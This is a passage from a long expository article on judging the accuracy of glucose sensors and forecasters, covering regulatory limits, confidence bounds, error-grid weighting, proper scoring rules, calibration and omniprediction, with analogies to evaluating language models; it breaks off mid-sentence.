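The rule also bans two errors outright. When the sensor shows less than 70, no matching blood glucose value may be above 180, and when it shows more than 180, none may be below 70. These bans match zone E of the Clarke grid, except that zone E also includes values of exactly 70 and 180. The rule doesn't mention the grid. It also limits errors in trends. No more than 1 percent of readings may show glucose rising by over 1 mg/dL a minute when it is actually falling by over 2, and the same limit applies in reverse.

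Many missed lows fall outside the bans, and the rule counts them like any other error of the same percentage. Suppose the sensor shows 72 when glucose is 52, low enough to need immediate action. The error is 38 percent, so the reading misses the narrow band but stays inside the wide one. The rule counts it the same as a reading of 138 when glucose is 100. Up to 30 percent of readings from 70 to 180 may miss the narrow band, and the rule doesn't limit how many of those may be missed lows.

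Makers must state on the label how often the sensor's alerts miss a low, but there is no limit on that figure either. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for the Eversense 365, an implanted sensor covered by a related rule, gives results for alarms that sound when the reading crosses a threshold. These alarms missed 8.6 percent of lows when set at 70 mg/dL and 23.1 percent when set at 55 mg/dL.

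### Allowing for chance

Under ISO 15197, a meter passes or fails on the share of results observed in the test, so it can pass by luck. A meter with 6 of 600 results outside zones A and B meets the limit, but its true rate of such results could be almost 2 percent.

The US sensor rule guards against this by comparing each percentage in the table with the lower one-sided 95 percent confidence bound instead of the observed share. This bound is roughly the lowest true share that could plausibly have produced the results. A sensor whose true share was below the bound would do this well in no more than one trial in twenty.

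Whether a sensor passes can depend on the lower bound. Innolitics' *Dexcom G6 Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* reproduces the FDA's summary for the first sensor to meet the rule. Among adults, 88.5 percent of the 1,920 readings below 70 mg/dL were within 15 mg/dL of the reference value. The lower bound was 85.4 percent, just above the required 85 percent.

If those 1,920 readings had been independent, the bound would have been about 87.3 percent. The actual bound matches what about 290 independent readings would give, presumably because the calculation accounted for similarity between readings from the same person. For the Eversense 365, the corresponding share was 87.2 percent and the bound was 86.3, nearly the result of treating all 3,040 readings as independent. If the Eversense readings were as similar to each other as the Dexcom readings were, the bound would be about 84.6, below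 the G6's limit. The G6's rule doesn't specify how to calculate the bound, so the choice of method could decide whether a sensor passes.

The numerical limits apply only to adults. For children, the maker must show similar accuracy or justify the lack of data, and the FDA decides whether that is acceptable. Only 76.1 percent of the G6's low readings in children were within 15 mg/dL, with a lower bound of 67.5 percent. The FDA still authorized the sensor for patients aged two and older.

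### Proposals outside the United States

European regulators have had no comparable rule. A sensor needs a CE mark to be sold in the European Union, but Torimoto and Okada explain that the mark has historically involved no accuracy standard specific to glucose sensors. In April 2026, *Strengthening Safety through Regulatory Standardisation for Continuous Glucose Monitoring Systems*, a joint statement by the Australian Diabetes Society and four other societies, proposed the US limits as minimum standards for Australia and New Zealand. The statement gives the limit for each of the two banned errors as "0 readings".

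The International Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine (IFCC) wants an international standard. Its working group on continuous monitoring has proposed a guideline with seven minimum requirements for the accuracy of individual readings (*Clinica Chimica Acta*, 2026). Each requirement sets, for a particular range, the share of readings that must be within a certain distance of the reference value. The guideline includes error grids among the results to report but sets no pass mark for them.

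Westgard (2025), in *CGM quality, compromised?*, objects that most of the seven requirements are too weak. Westgard uses the sigma scale from industrial quality control, which counts how many standard deviations of a device's error fit inside the tolerance. Most of the requirements are below 3 sigma, which Westgard describes as the usual minimum elsewhere. For example, Westgard calculates that requiring 85 percent of readings to be within 20 percent corresponds to 2.6 sigma and allows the error to have a standard deviation of 7.7 percent.

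The requirement allows more variation than Westgard's figure of 7.7 percent. With that standard deviation and no bias, about 99 percent of readings would be within 20 percent. The figure seems to include the 1.5 sigma that quality engineers customarily add for drift over time. Without that margin, the requirement permits a standard deviation of about 14 percent.

The same objection applies to the US rule, which Torimoto and Okada call the most stringent in the world. A sensor whose errors have a standard deviation of about 14.5 percent would have 70 percent of its readings within 15 percent. Comparing sensors with laboratory tests is a little unfair, since a wearer who doubts a reading gets another one five minutes later. But the second reading helps less if the sensor consistently reads too high, or if an insulin pump acts on the first reading before anyone sees it.

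### How many cases a claim about rare errors needs

A clean trial doesn't prove that a banned error never happens. Suppose a severe error has probability $p$ in each case and the cases are independent. The chance of seeing none in $n$ cases is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95 percent confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

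Statisticians call this the rule of three. If one severe error does occur, the 3 becomes about 4.7.

| Claim about the severe error rate | Cases needed with no errors | Cases needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| Below 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 |

If a language model makes no severe errors on a benchmark of 1,000 questions, the result shows only that its rate of severe errors is below about 1 in 330. The bound is much weaker if most of the questions are harmless. If only 50 of them concern a decision that could seriously injure someone, the model could still make a severe error in up to 6 percent of such decisions.

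The Eversense trial compared about 40,500 sensor readings with blood glucose and found no banned errors. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 13,500, or about eight banned errors a year for a wearer who gets 288 readings a day. The Australian statement recommends at least 12,000 pairs of readings for adults. If a trial of that size found no banned errors, the true rate could still be as high as 26 a year for the same wearer.

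Even these figures are optimistic, because all 40,500 readings came from only 110 people. Tetracycline antibiotics can make this sensor read too low, and another drug might have an unknown effect on it. If nobody in the trial took that drug, more readings from the same people would not reveal the problem. The sample size for a fault that affects only some wearers is therefore 110, and up to 2.7 percent of wearers could have such a fault without a single case appearing in the trial.

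Larger trials quickly become impractical. Krouwer calculates that even 10 million meter results with none in zone E would be consistent with as many as 29 dangerous results a year from a meter with 1 percent of the US market. This is higher than the 24 given by the rule of three because Krouwer uses a two-sided interval. Krouwer therefore recommends that makers also list the ways a meter could fail, prevent those failures where possible, and monitor results after the meter goes on sale. Krouwer thinks a zone E result in a trial should prompt a search for its cause but isn't by itself a reason to reject the meter.

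The US sensor rule is harsher. A single banned error means failure, so a maker that collects more readings is more likely to fail. A sensor with a true rate of one banned error in 20,000 readings has a 55 percent chance of producing none in a trial with 12,000 readings, but about a 13 percent chance with 40,000. A ban therefore needs a minimum number of test cases, or makers can improve their chances of passing by testing less.

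Zero-error tests also reject many products that are good enough. If the limit is 1 error in 10,000 cases and the test has 30,000 cases, a model with half the permitted error rate will fail 78 percent of the time. A model needs an error rate of a tenth of the limit to have a 74 percent chance of passing.

### An illustration: drug doses from a language model

A standard of the same form for a language model that gives drug doses might look like this. The numbers here are invented, and pharmacists would need to set the numbers in a real standard.

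| Part of the standard | For glucose devices | For the dosing model |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance that varies by range | 15 mg/dL below 100, 15% from 100 upward | 95% of doses within 5% of the reference value for drugs such as digoxin, where a small excess can be toxic, and within 20% for safer drugs |
| Limit on the tail | 99% of results in zones A and B | 99% of doses that pharmacists rate as unlikely to cause harm |
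| Confidence bound | Lower bound above the required share | Lower bounds, not observed shares, must exceed 95% and 99% |
| Forbidden errors | No reading above 180 when glucose is below 70 | No tenfold overdose, and no drug to which the patient has a recorded allergy, in 30,000 cases |

The model could easily meet these limits by refusing to answer, so the standard would also have to require it to answer a minimum share of the questions, just as the FDA sets a minimum range that meters must cover. The 30,000 cases would have to be as independent as possible. Rewording each of 300 prescriptions a hundred times would produce 30,000 prompts, but if the model's mistakes depend mainly on the drug and the patient, the evidence would be closer to that from 300 cases, which is enough to support a limit of only 1 in 100.

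Finding no forbidden errors in 30,000 independent cases would support an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 on the rate of such errors. If patients asked the model for 100,000 doses a day, that limit would still allow ten forbidden errors daily.

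## From a grid to a score and a decision rule

A pass-or-fail standard doesn't rank the devices that meet it, so someone choosing between them needs a number to compare. An evaluator can get one from an error grid by giving each zone a consequence weight and averaging the weights over all readings. This average is the expected loss, with the zones as the possible outcomes.

Martinsson, Schliep and colleagues (2019), in *Blood Glucose Prediction with Variance Estimation Using Recurrent Neural Networks*, used a finer version. They trained a neural network to predict the glucose of six people with type 1 diabetes, looked up each prediction's risk rating on the surveillance error grid, and averaged the ratings. For forecasts 30 minutes ahead, patient 575 had the worst RMSE, at 21.7 mg/dL against 20.3 for patient 591, but patient 591 had the worst average risk, at 0.256 against 0.224 for patient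 575. A developer who looked only at RMSE might work on the wrong patient's forecasts first.

### Choosing numbers for the zones

The zone letters rank errors by severity, but an average also depends on how much worse each zone is than the one before. The obvious scoring, from 0 for A to 4 for E, counts four errors in zone B as being as bad as one in zone E. On the Parkes grid, this means that four errors that have little or no effect count as much as one that could be dangerous. The surveillance grid has a milder form of the same problem, because averaging clinicians' ratings assumes that an extreme risk (4) is exactly four times as bad as a slight one (1).

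The zone counts in *Accuracy of a novel calibratable real-time continuous glucose monitoring device* show how much the choice of weights can matter. Among 1,907 readings from people outside hospital, the FreeStyle Libre sensor had 559 in zone B of the Parkes grid and 18 in zone C. An add-on that recalibrates the Libre's signal had 224 in B and 12 in C. Neither had any in D or E. The table gives the weighted totals for four choices of weights.

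| Weight of B | Weight of C | Libre total | Calibrated add-on total | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 595 | 248 | 58% |
| 1 | 10 | 739 | 344 | 53% |
| 1 | 100 | 2,359 | 1,424 | 40% |
| 0 | 1 | 18 | 12 | 33% |

The add-on has a lower expected cost with any sensible weights because it makes fewer errors in both zones. Whether calibration cuts that cost by more than half or only by a third depends on the weights the evaluator picked.

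### What merging zones hides

The last row of the table shows the result of merging zones A and B. Merging gives B a weight of 0 and every worse zone the same weight. Before calibration, the add-on and the Libre had the same number of readings in zone C, so their merged figures are equal even though the add-on had 37 more readings in zone B.

Treating zones C to E alike can hide more serious differences. *Uncertainty-aware fourier-encoded attentive Bi-GRU for non-invasive blood glucose estimation* describes a model that estimates glucose from optical and electrical signals at the skin. It put 99.1 percent of its estimates in zones A and B of the Clarke grid, which the paper calls clinically acceptable. The other 0.9 percent all fell in zone D, at very low or very high glucose, where the dataset had few examples. If such extreme values made up 5 percent of the test cases, the model would have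 missed 18 percent of them.

A high merged figure is also easier to reach than it looks. In *Limitations of Statistical Measures of Error in Assessing the Accuracy*, Tamborlane, Beck and colleagues (2005) shuffled sensor data to pair each reading with a randomly chosen reference value. On the Clarke grid, 78 percent of these pairs still landed in zone A or B. A sensor that scores 89 percent on similar data is therefore only halfway between random pairing and a perfect score. The score for random pairing would be even higher for patients whose glucose is nearly always normal.

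Some researchers instead merge all the zones outside A. *Uncertainty quantification in neural network-based glucose prediction for diabetes* (2026) evaluates forecasts by the share in zone A of the DTS grid, so a mild error outside that zone counts the same as an extreme one.

### What each score rewards

A meter simply displays what it measures, but a forecaster who is unsure has to decide which number to report, and the best choice depends on the score. Suppose a forecaster knows that someone's glucose in half an hour will be 100 mg/dL with probability 0.8 and 60 with probability 0.2. If the forecaster reports $x$, the expected squared error is

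$$0.8\,(x-100)^2 + 0.2\,(x-60)^2$$

This is smallest at the mean, $x = 0.8 \times 100 + 0.2 \times 60 = 92$. Reporting the mean always minimizes expected squared error, even here, where the forecaster knows that the glucose value will not be 92.

Absolute error rewards the median, the value with half the probability on either side. The reason is easiest to see with unequal penalties. Let each mg/dL of overestimation cost $a$ and each mg/dL of underestimation cost $b$, and let $F(x)$ be the probability that the true value is at or below $x$. Raising the report slightly adds $a$ per mg/dL if the true value is at or below $x$ and saves $b$ if it is above. The best report is where the two effects balance:

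$$a\,F(x) = b\,\bigl(1 - F(x)\bigr) \quad\Rightarrow\quad F(x) = \frac{b}{a+b}$$

With equal penalties, $F(x)$ is one half, which gives the median. If the penalty for overestimates is nine times the penalty for underestimates, $F(x)$ is one tenth, and the forecaster should report the 10 percent quantile, the value that glucose has a 10 percent chance of falling below. For a bell curve centered on 100 with a standard deviation of 15, that quantile is about 81.

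*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows that percentage errors, such as those averaged in MARD, tend to favor severe underestimates. In the example, the best report under MARD is still 100, but it drops to 60 once the probability of the low exceeds 37.5 percent. Under absolute error, it drops to 60 only above 50 percent.

Gneiting also proves that if an evaluator multiplies a loss by a consequence weight that depends on the true value, the forecaster should report as if each outcome's probability had been multiplied by that weight and the results rescaled to sum to 1. Suppose errors count five times as much when glucose is truly low. The low's probability of 0.2 is multiplied to 1.0 and the normal value's stays at 0.8, so the forecaster should behave as if the low had a 56 percent chance (1.0 / 1.8). Under squared error, the best report falls from 92 to 78. It would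 fall below 70, the level at which the user would eat sugar, only if errors on lows counted more than 12 times as much.

| Score | Best report (mg/dL) |
|---|---|
| Squared error | 92 |
| Absolute error or MARD | 100 |
| Overestimates cost nine times as much per mg/dL | 60 |
| Squared error, true lows weighted by 5 | 78 |
| Share in zone A of the Clarke grid | Anything from 80 to 120 |

The last row comes from zone A's 20 percent tolerance. A score that counts only hits within a tolerance rewards reporting the middle of the most likely range, regardless of what lies outside it. Here the forecaster scores best by ignoring a one-in-five chance of low glucose, although the evaluator presumably chose an error grid to catch such cases.

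### Judging a forecaster by an undisclosed score

All these reports are based on the same knowledge. If a forecaster reports 92 because it expects to be scored by squared error, and the evaluator uses a different score, the result will partly measure that mistaken expectation.

Gneiting shows how bad this can get by simulating 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset. One forecaster knows the process behind the values and reports the true mean each day. Another always reports 5, and a third always reports 0.05. By squared error, the informed forecaster wins easily. By absolute error, it loses narrowly to the one who always reports 0.05, averaging 0.97 against 0.96, and by absolute percentage error it does about 18 times worse. When told that the score is absolute error, the informed forecaster reports the median instead of the mean and wins with 0.86.

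Gneiting's remedy is either to tell forecasters the score beforehand or to ask them for a specific quantity, such as the mean or the 10 percent quantile, and use a score that rewards it. *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (2021) makes the same recommendation, because forecasters then do best by reporting truthfully. An evaluator who applies an error grid to models trained on squared error does neither. The grid still shows what would happen to patients who acted on those outputs, but not which model is more informative about their future glucose.

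### The probability at which to act

Many decisions come down to acting or not acting. Let $p$ be the probability that glucose will be low, $c_{FN}$ the cost of missing a low (a false negative) and $c_{FP}$ the cost of a needless alarm (a false positive). Correct decisions cost nothing. Sounding the alarm has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$, and staying silent has an expected cost of $p\,c_{FN}$. The alarm is at least as good when

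$$(1-p)\,c_{FP} \le p\,c_{FN} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p \ge \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP} + c_{FN}}$$

The fraction on the right is the decision threshold. If a missed low is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9 percent, so the alarm should sound even when the chance of a low is one in ten. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general version, in which correct decisions can carry penalties too. The same reasoning can determine when a language model should withhold an answer.

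Only the ratio of the two harms matters. Nobody has to assign a number to the harm of a seizure, as long as they can say how many needless alarms they would accept to avoid one missed low.

The threshold can also change from case to case. In an example from Elkan, a bank gains \$20 by refusing a fraudulent card payment and loses \$20 by refusing a legitimate one. If it approves a payment, it loses the full amount if the payment is fraudulent and earns 2 percent of it if the payment is legitimate. On these figures, the bank should refuse a \$100 payment when the probability of fraud is above about 15 percent, and a \$1,000 payment when it is above about 4 percent. The bank needs only one fraud model and can recalculate the threshold for each payment.

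Costs must be measured from a common baseline before they can be added up. Elkan criticizes the cost table of a well-known German loan dataset, which assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 to the two correct decisions. Refusing a loan leaves the bank with the same amount of money whoever the applicant is, so both kinds of refusal should have the same cost. The consistent version assigns 0 to every refusal and counts a repaid loan as a gain of 1. Under either version, the bank should refuse when the probability of default is at least 1/6, so the inconsistency doesn't change its decisions, but it does distort comparisons of total cost between banks with different mixes of applicants. Grid scores have the same weakness if they give every zone A reading a weight of 0, since even a correctly detected low interrupts the patient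 and means they have to eat a snack.

### When the best report is no longer the best estimate

The forecaster in the earlier example assigns an 80 percent chance to 100 mg/dL and a 20 percent chance to 60. Suppose it can report only one glucose value, and the user will act if that value is below 70. If the penalty is 10 for a hidden low and 1 for a false low, a report above 70 has an expected penalty of $0.2 \times 10 = 2$, and a report below 70 has an expected penalty of $0.8 \times 1 = 0.8$. The forecaster should therefore report a value below 70, although the mean is 92 and the most likely value is 100. The penalties don't determine which value below 70 it should report, since 69 and 45 have the same expected penalty.

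Shading means moving a report away from the best estimate to avoid the worse error. It is harmless if one person uses the number for one decision, because the report is then just an alarm in the form of a glucose value. It can cause harm when others use the number too. A parent who considers a missed low only three times as bad as a false alarm has a threshold of 1/4 and shouldn't act on a 20 percent chance of a low, but will act on a report of 69. An insulin pump that treats 69 as the best estimate may withhold insulin from someone whose glucose will most likely be 100.

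Neither can undo the shading, because the forecaster might report 69 whether the chance of a low is 10 percent or 90 percent. A cautious user who adds a safety margin also guards against the same risk twice. If the forecaster instead states the probability of a low, here 20 percent, the parent and the original user can each compare it with their own threshold.

### Proper scoring rules

Forecasters can also misstate probabilities. A forecaster who expects users to ignore small risks might state 40 percent when they believe the probability is 20 percent. A proper scoring rule removes the incentive to misstate, because the forecaster's expected penalty is lowest when they state the probability they believe. The rule is strictly proper if stating any other probability gives a higher expected penalty.

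The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability $q$ and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the forecaster believes the probability is $p$, its expected score is

$$p\,(1-q)^2 + (1-p)\,q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p\,(1-p)$$

The second term doesn't depend on $q$, so the forecaster does best by stating $q = p$. The absolute difference is not a proper score, because a forecaster who believes the probability is 20 percent expects a penalty of 0.32 for stating 20 percent but only 0.20 for stating 0 percent.

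The penalties for misses and false alarms also define a proper scoring rule. The evaluator converts each stated probability into an alarm or silence at the 1/11 threshold, then assigns a penalty of 10 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm. Forecasters can't lower their expected penalty by misstating their probabilities, but the rule isn't strictly proper because 20 percent and 90 percent both trigger an alarm. More generally, Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025) state in *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* that building the best predictor for a single decision maker is equivalent to minimizing a proper loss.

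The Brier score combines the costs of many such users. Imagine users with thresholds $t$ spread evenly from 0 to 1, each of whom pays $t$ for a false alarm and $1-t$ for a miss. If the event doesn't happen, everyone with a threshold up to $q$ has a false alarm. If it does happen, everyone with a threshold above $q$ has a miss. Their total costs are

$$\int_0^q t\,dt = \frac{q^2}{2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \int_q^1 (1-t)\,dt = \frac{(1-q)^2}{2}$$

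which are exactly half the Brier score in each case. Even this neutral-looking score therefore contains a view about consequences, since only a tenth of its imaginary users have thresholds below 10 percent. If most real users have thresholds in that range, the evaluator can give low thresholds more weight. Any mixture of proper rules is still proper, so the score can reflect what matters to patients without giving the forecaster a reason to shade.

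### Why calibrated probabilities can serve any costs

Elkan recommends training a classifier on the data as they are, then using its probability estimates to calculate the best decisions.

1. The user knows what each action would cost under each outcome.
2. The forecaster is calibrated: among all the cases in which it states a probability of $q$, the event happens in a fraction $q$.
3. The user chooses an action from the stated probability alone.

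An action $a$ has loss $\ell(1,a)$ if the event happens and $\ell(0,a)$ if it doesn't. If the forecaster is calibrated, the average loss of $a$ across all cases with a stated probability of $q$ is $q\,\ell(1,a) + (1-q)\,\ell(0,a)$. The user can calculate this for every action and choose the one with the lowest average loss, and no other rule based on $q$ alone does better. The definition of calibration doesn't involve losses, so the same forecaster can serve people whose losses are completely different.

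The argument fails if the forecaster is miscalibrated, but the error doesn't hurt all users equally. Suppose the forecaster says 5 percent when lows actually happen in 15 percent of such cases. A user with a threshold of 1/11 stays silent and has an average loss of 1.5, when an alarm would have reduced it to 0.85. The parent with a threshold of 1/4 would stay silent at either 5 or 15 percent, so the error makes no difference to them. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) describes a measure based on this idea, the calibration decision loss, which is the most any user could lose by trusting the forecaster when payoffs are scaled from 0 to 1.

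A nearly calibrated forecast can still lead to bad decisions. Suppose a forecaster says 49.9 percent in half of all cases, and the event always happens, and says 50.1 percent in the other half, and it never happens. Changing each forecast by a tenth of a percentage point would make it perfectly calibrated at 50 percent, so it would score very well on a measure that tolerates small shifts. Yet someone who acts whenever the forecast is above 50 percent would be wrong every time. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (2026) proves that such failures are possible however small the measured error is, and repairs them by adding a little random noise to the forecast before the decision. In this example, noise would reduce the user's errors to about half of all cases. Reversing every decision would work better for this user, but *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) points out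 that a correction designed for one loss may not suit another.

Calibration over all cases can also hide errors within groups. For example, a forecaster might always give a 10 percent chance of a low, when lows actually follow in 20 percent of cases soon after an insulin dose and 5 percent of other cases. If a third of the cases come soon after a dose, the forecaster is perfectly calibrated overall. But a user with an alarm threshold of 1/11 will get an alarm every time, even though the risk is high enough to justify one only in the cases soon after a dose.

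Acting on a forecast can change the outcome. The user needs the probability of low blood sugar if they do nothing. If people in the data ate sugar whenever they expected a low, they prevented many of those lows, and a forecaster calibrated to the remaining ones would understate that probability.

### Omniprediction

A forecaster that always predicts the overall frequency of lows is calibrated but useless, because it can't distinguish a dangerous evening from a safe one. *Omnipredictors* (2021) introduced a stronger guarantee, which also requires the predictor to compete with a chosen set of alternatives.

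Let $x$ be what the forecaster knows about a case, $y$ the outcome, $\mathcal{L}$ a family of losses and $\mathcal{C}$ a set of rival models that choose actions directly. For each loss $\ell$, let $k_\ell(q)$ be the best action if the probability is $q$. For the alarm with a threshold of 1/11, $k_\ell$ is simply "sound it if $q$ is at least 1/11". A predictor $p$ is an omnipredictor if, for every loss in $\mathcal{L}$,

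$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell\bigl(y, k_\ell(p(x))\bigr)\bigr] \le \min_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(y, c(x))\bigr] + \varepsilon$$

A user who applies their own costs to $p$ does at most $\varepsilon$ worse than if they had picked the best rival for those costs. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025) emphasizes that this goes against the conventional wisdom that each new loss requires training a new model.

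*Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) explains that the true probabilities would satisfy the inequality for any losses and any rivals. But no forecaster has those probabilities. The guarantee is weaker and more realistic because it depends on the rivals. A predictor that always states the overall frequency fails if some rival can clearly do better for even one of the losses. But if none of the rivals can anticipate lows, an omnipredictor doesn't have to. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (2026) proves that any predictor between an omnipredictor and the true probabilities is also an omnipredictor, so an omnipredictor can move closer to the true probabilities without losing the guarantee.

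Early methods for building omnipredictors relied on multicalibration, which is calibration both overall and within many overlapping groups. Multicalibration also deals with problems like the one after an insulin dose. But Gibbs and Tibshirani prove that it is strictly harder to achieve than omniprediction, so methods that rely on it need more data than necessary. They also give an algorithm for proper losses that doesn't go through multicalibration.

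These results mostly concern yes-or-no outcomes. *Omnipredictors for Regression and the Approximate Rank of Convex Functions* (2024) explains that such outcomes are easier because a single probability fully describes them. A glucose forecast has to include more, because the chance of falling below 70 doesn't show whether the low would be 65 or 40.

Martinsson and colleagues' network offers a practical compromise by outputting a mean and a standard deviation, which describe a bell curve. The user can calculate the probability of a low from these two numbers, but only if the bell curve fits. The forecast of 100 or 60 mg/dL used above has a mean of 92 and a standard deviation of 16. A bell curve with those values puts the chance of a reading below 70 at 8.5 percent instead of 20 percent. Because 8.5 percent is just under the threshold of 1/11, the alarm would not sound.

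## Who sets the weights, and how to compare models when weights are disputed

Choosing the best action is simple arithmetic once each kind of error has a weight, but somebody has to set the weights. Suppose two language models answer the same 100 medical questions. Model A makes 20 minor errors and 1 severe one, while model B makes 8 minor errors and 3 severe ones. Agreeing that a severe error is worse than a minor one doesn't settle which model is better. If a severe error counts as two minor ones, B has the lower total, at 14 against 22. If it counts as ten, A has the lower total, at 30 against 38.

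### What each way of asking can measure

Hospitals already sort errors by harm. The index of the US National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP) runs from category A, circumstances that could cause an error, to category I, an error that may have contributed to a death. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) uses five levels of harm: none, mild, moderate, severe and death. Like the zones of an error grid, the levels on both scales are ranked, but the scales don't specify how much worse one level is than another. Numbering the NCC MERP categories from 1 to 9 and averaging them would make a death (9) count only 2.25 times as much as an error that required extra monitoring but did no harm (4).

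The NCC MERP index also classifies errors by what happened, not what could have happened. A tenfold overdose is category B if a pharmacist intercepts it and category I if it kills the patient. Someone who grades a model's answer before anyone acts on it has to estimate how likely each outcome is.

Judges who struggle to rate a harm can often say which of two harms is worse. Pairwise choices like these give an order. If judges disagree, they can also give distances, provided that a statistical model of the choices holds. In the Bradley-Terry model, the share of judges who call error $i$ worse than error $j$ depends on the difference between their positions $u_i$ and $u_j$:

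$$P(i \text{ worse than } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_i - u_j)}}$$

If 73 percent of judges call $i$ worse, the two errors are 1 unit apart, and if 88 percent do, they are 2 units apart. Best-worst choices collect the same information faster, because a judge who picks the worst and the least bad of four errors settles five of the six possible pairs. But both methods measure agreement, which isn't the same as harm. Nearly everyone would call a broken leg worse than a rash, and a death worse than a broken leg, so we learn little from their answers about how much worse the death is.

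Accurate distances between errors don't determine the weights unless the scale also has a zero point. Suppose judges place a minor error at 1 and a severe one at 9, which gives A a total of 29 and B a total of 35, so A ranks first. Adding 5 to both positions keeps the distance between them the same, but if correct answers still count as 0, the totals become 134 and 90, and B ranks first. A stays ahead only if correct answers move up by 5 too. Judges therefore have to place "no error" on the same scale, so that the evaluator can measure every weight from it. Without that zero point, it doesn't make sense to say that one error is six times as bad as another.

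A trade-off question asks for that ratio directly. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a doctor who would do no more than 10 biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. The doctor accepts up to nine unnecessary biopsies for each cancer found, so a missed cancer counts nine times as much as an unnecessary biopsy. *When impact trials are not feasible* has a similar example from kidney care, in which a provider would rather have five patients get a blood vessel prepared for dialysis too early than one patient get it too late. Preparing it too late therefore counts as five times as bad as preparing it too early, which sets the decision threshold at 1/6.

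| Method | What it yields |
|---|---|
| Ordered harm categories | Order |
| Pairwise or best-worst choices | Order, plus distances if judges disagree enough and the statistical model holds |
| Ratings from 0 to 100 | Distances if judges use the scale evenly, and ratios if they also rate a correct answer |
| Trade-off questions | Ratios |

### Severity ratings from people and language models

Surveys like those behind the glucose grids take time, so an evaluator might ask a language model how bad each error is. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works on image descriptions in *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* They wrote correct Chinese descriptions of people in photographs, then changed one character to misstate the person's gender, age, clothing color or clothing type. Judges saw the wrong descriptions in two conditions, one with the photograph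 and one with the correct description in its place, so eight images with four errors each made 64 items.

Twenty-five university students rated the quality of each description on a slider from 0 to 100, without knowing that all of them contained errors. Four language models each rated them three times. GPT-4o and Doubao, which can process images, did both conditions, while DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 did only the text condition. The table gives the average ratings implied by the study's statistical estimates. A lower rating means a more severe error.

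| Error | People, image | People, text | GPT-4o, image | GPT-4o, text | Doubao, image | Doubao, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 25 | 26 | 37 | 70 | 25 | 44 |
| Clothing color | 33 | 38 | 48 | 79 | 29 | 62 |
| Age | 53 | 51 | 46 | 78 | 39 | 66 |
| Clothing type | 53 | 59 | 59 | 87 | 35 | 70 |

People and models both rated gender errors as the worst, but they differed on color. People who saw the image rated color errors 20 points below age errors, while GPT-4o and both DeepSeek models rated them slightly above. On text, only Doubao reproduced the human order, with a gap of 4 points between age and color errors, compared with 12 for people. Sun and colleagues suggest that the models had learned social norms about gender but lacked the human brain's special processing of color, though the experiment didn't test that explanation.

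On text, the models' ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.72 to 0.78, with DeepSeek-V3 the highest. But correlation ignores the level of the ratings, and GPT-4o's text ratings ranged from 70 to 87 while people's ranged from 26 to 59. If an evaluator subtracted each rating from 100 to get a weight, a clothing-type error would have a weight of 13 using GPT-4o's ratings and 41 using people's.

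The human ratings wouldn't give usable weights either, because nobody rated a correct description. If people would have given one a score of 100, a color error is 1.4 times as bad as an age error when the image is visible, but if they would have given it 80, a color error is 1.7 times as bad. The human ranking of errors also isn't stable. In the 2020 experiment that Sun and colleagues adapted, people rated color errors as the worst and age errors as the mildest. All these ratings measure the quality of a description rather than what would happen to someone who relied on it, and a judge of medical or legal errors would have to work out those consequences first. The four models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

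### Whose costs count

A false glucose alarm at 3 a.m. wakes the wearer. It may also lead to a phone call to the clinic, but it costs the insurer nothing. A missed low that ends in an emergency room visit harms all three. The insurer would therefore accept more false alarms to avoid one missed low than the wearer would, and a device designed around the insurer's weights alone would be one that people switch off.

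People in the same role also weigh errors differently. Vickers and colleagues describe a patient with school-age children who wants to find any lethal cancer while it is curable, and an older patient whose doctor doubts that early detection would help. The younger patient should have a biopsy at a much lower risk of cancer than the older one. Official guidelines vary as well, and have set the risk of breast cancer at which a woman should take tamoxifen, a preventive drug, at both 1.66 percent and 3 percent. At the lower figure, leaving a future cancer untreated counts 59 times as much as treating someone needlessly, and at the higher one, 32 times as much.

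These differences favor local weights. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) says that costs depend heavily on the application and that evaluators should usually set them with experts in the task. A hospital that can handle false alarms cheaply has no reason to adopt the weights of a hospital where they are expensive to handle.

The best argument for fixed public weights is that people with a stake in the result will otherwise choose weights that suit them. After seeing the results, the maker of model B only has to argue that a severe error counts as much as five minor ones. If a public body announces the weights beforehand, makers can't choose them to fit the results. Readers can also compare studies, and patients can see how errors are weighted and object.

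Public weights suit a published ranking, while local weights suit decisions about which model to use and when to act. They conflict only when a clinic chooses a model from a ranking whose weights differ from its own. An evaluator can mostly prevent this problem by publishing each model's error count at each severity level alongside its weighted score, so that the clinic can recalculate the ranking with its own weights.

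### Reporting the crossing point

The evaluator can also calculate the weight at which the ranking changes. If a minor error counts as 1 and a severe error counts as $w$, A's total is $20 + w$ and B's is $8 + 3w$. They are equal when

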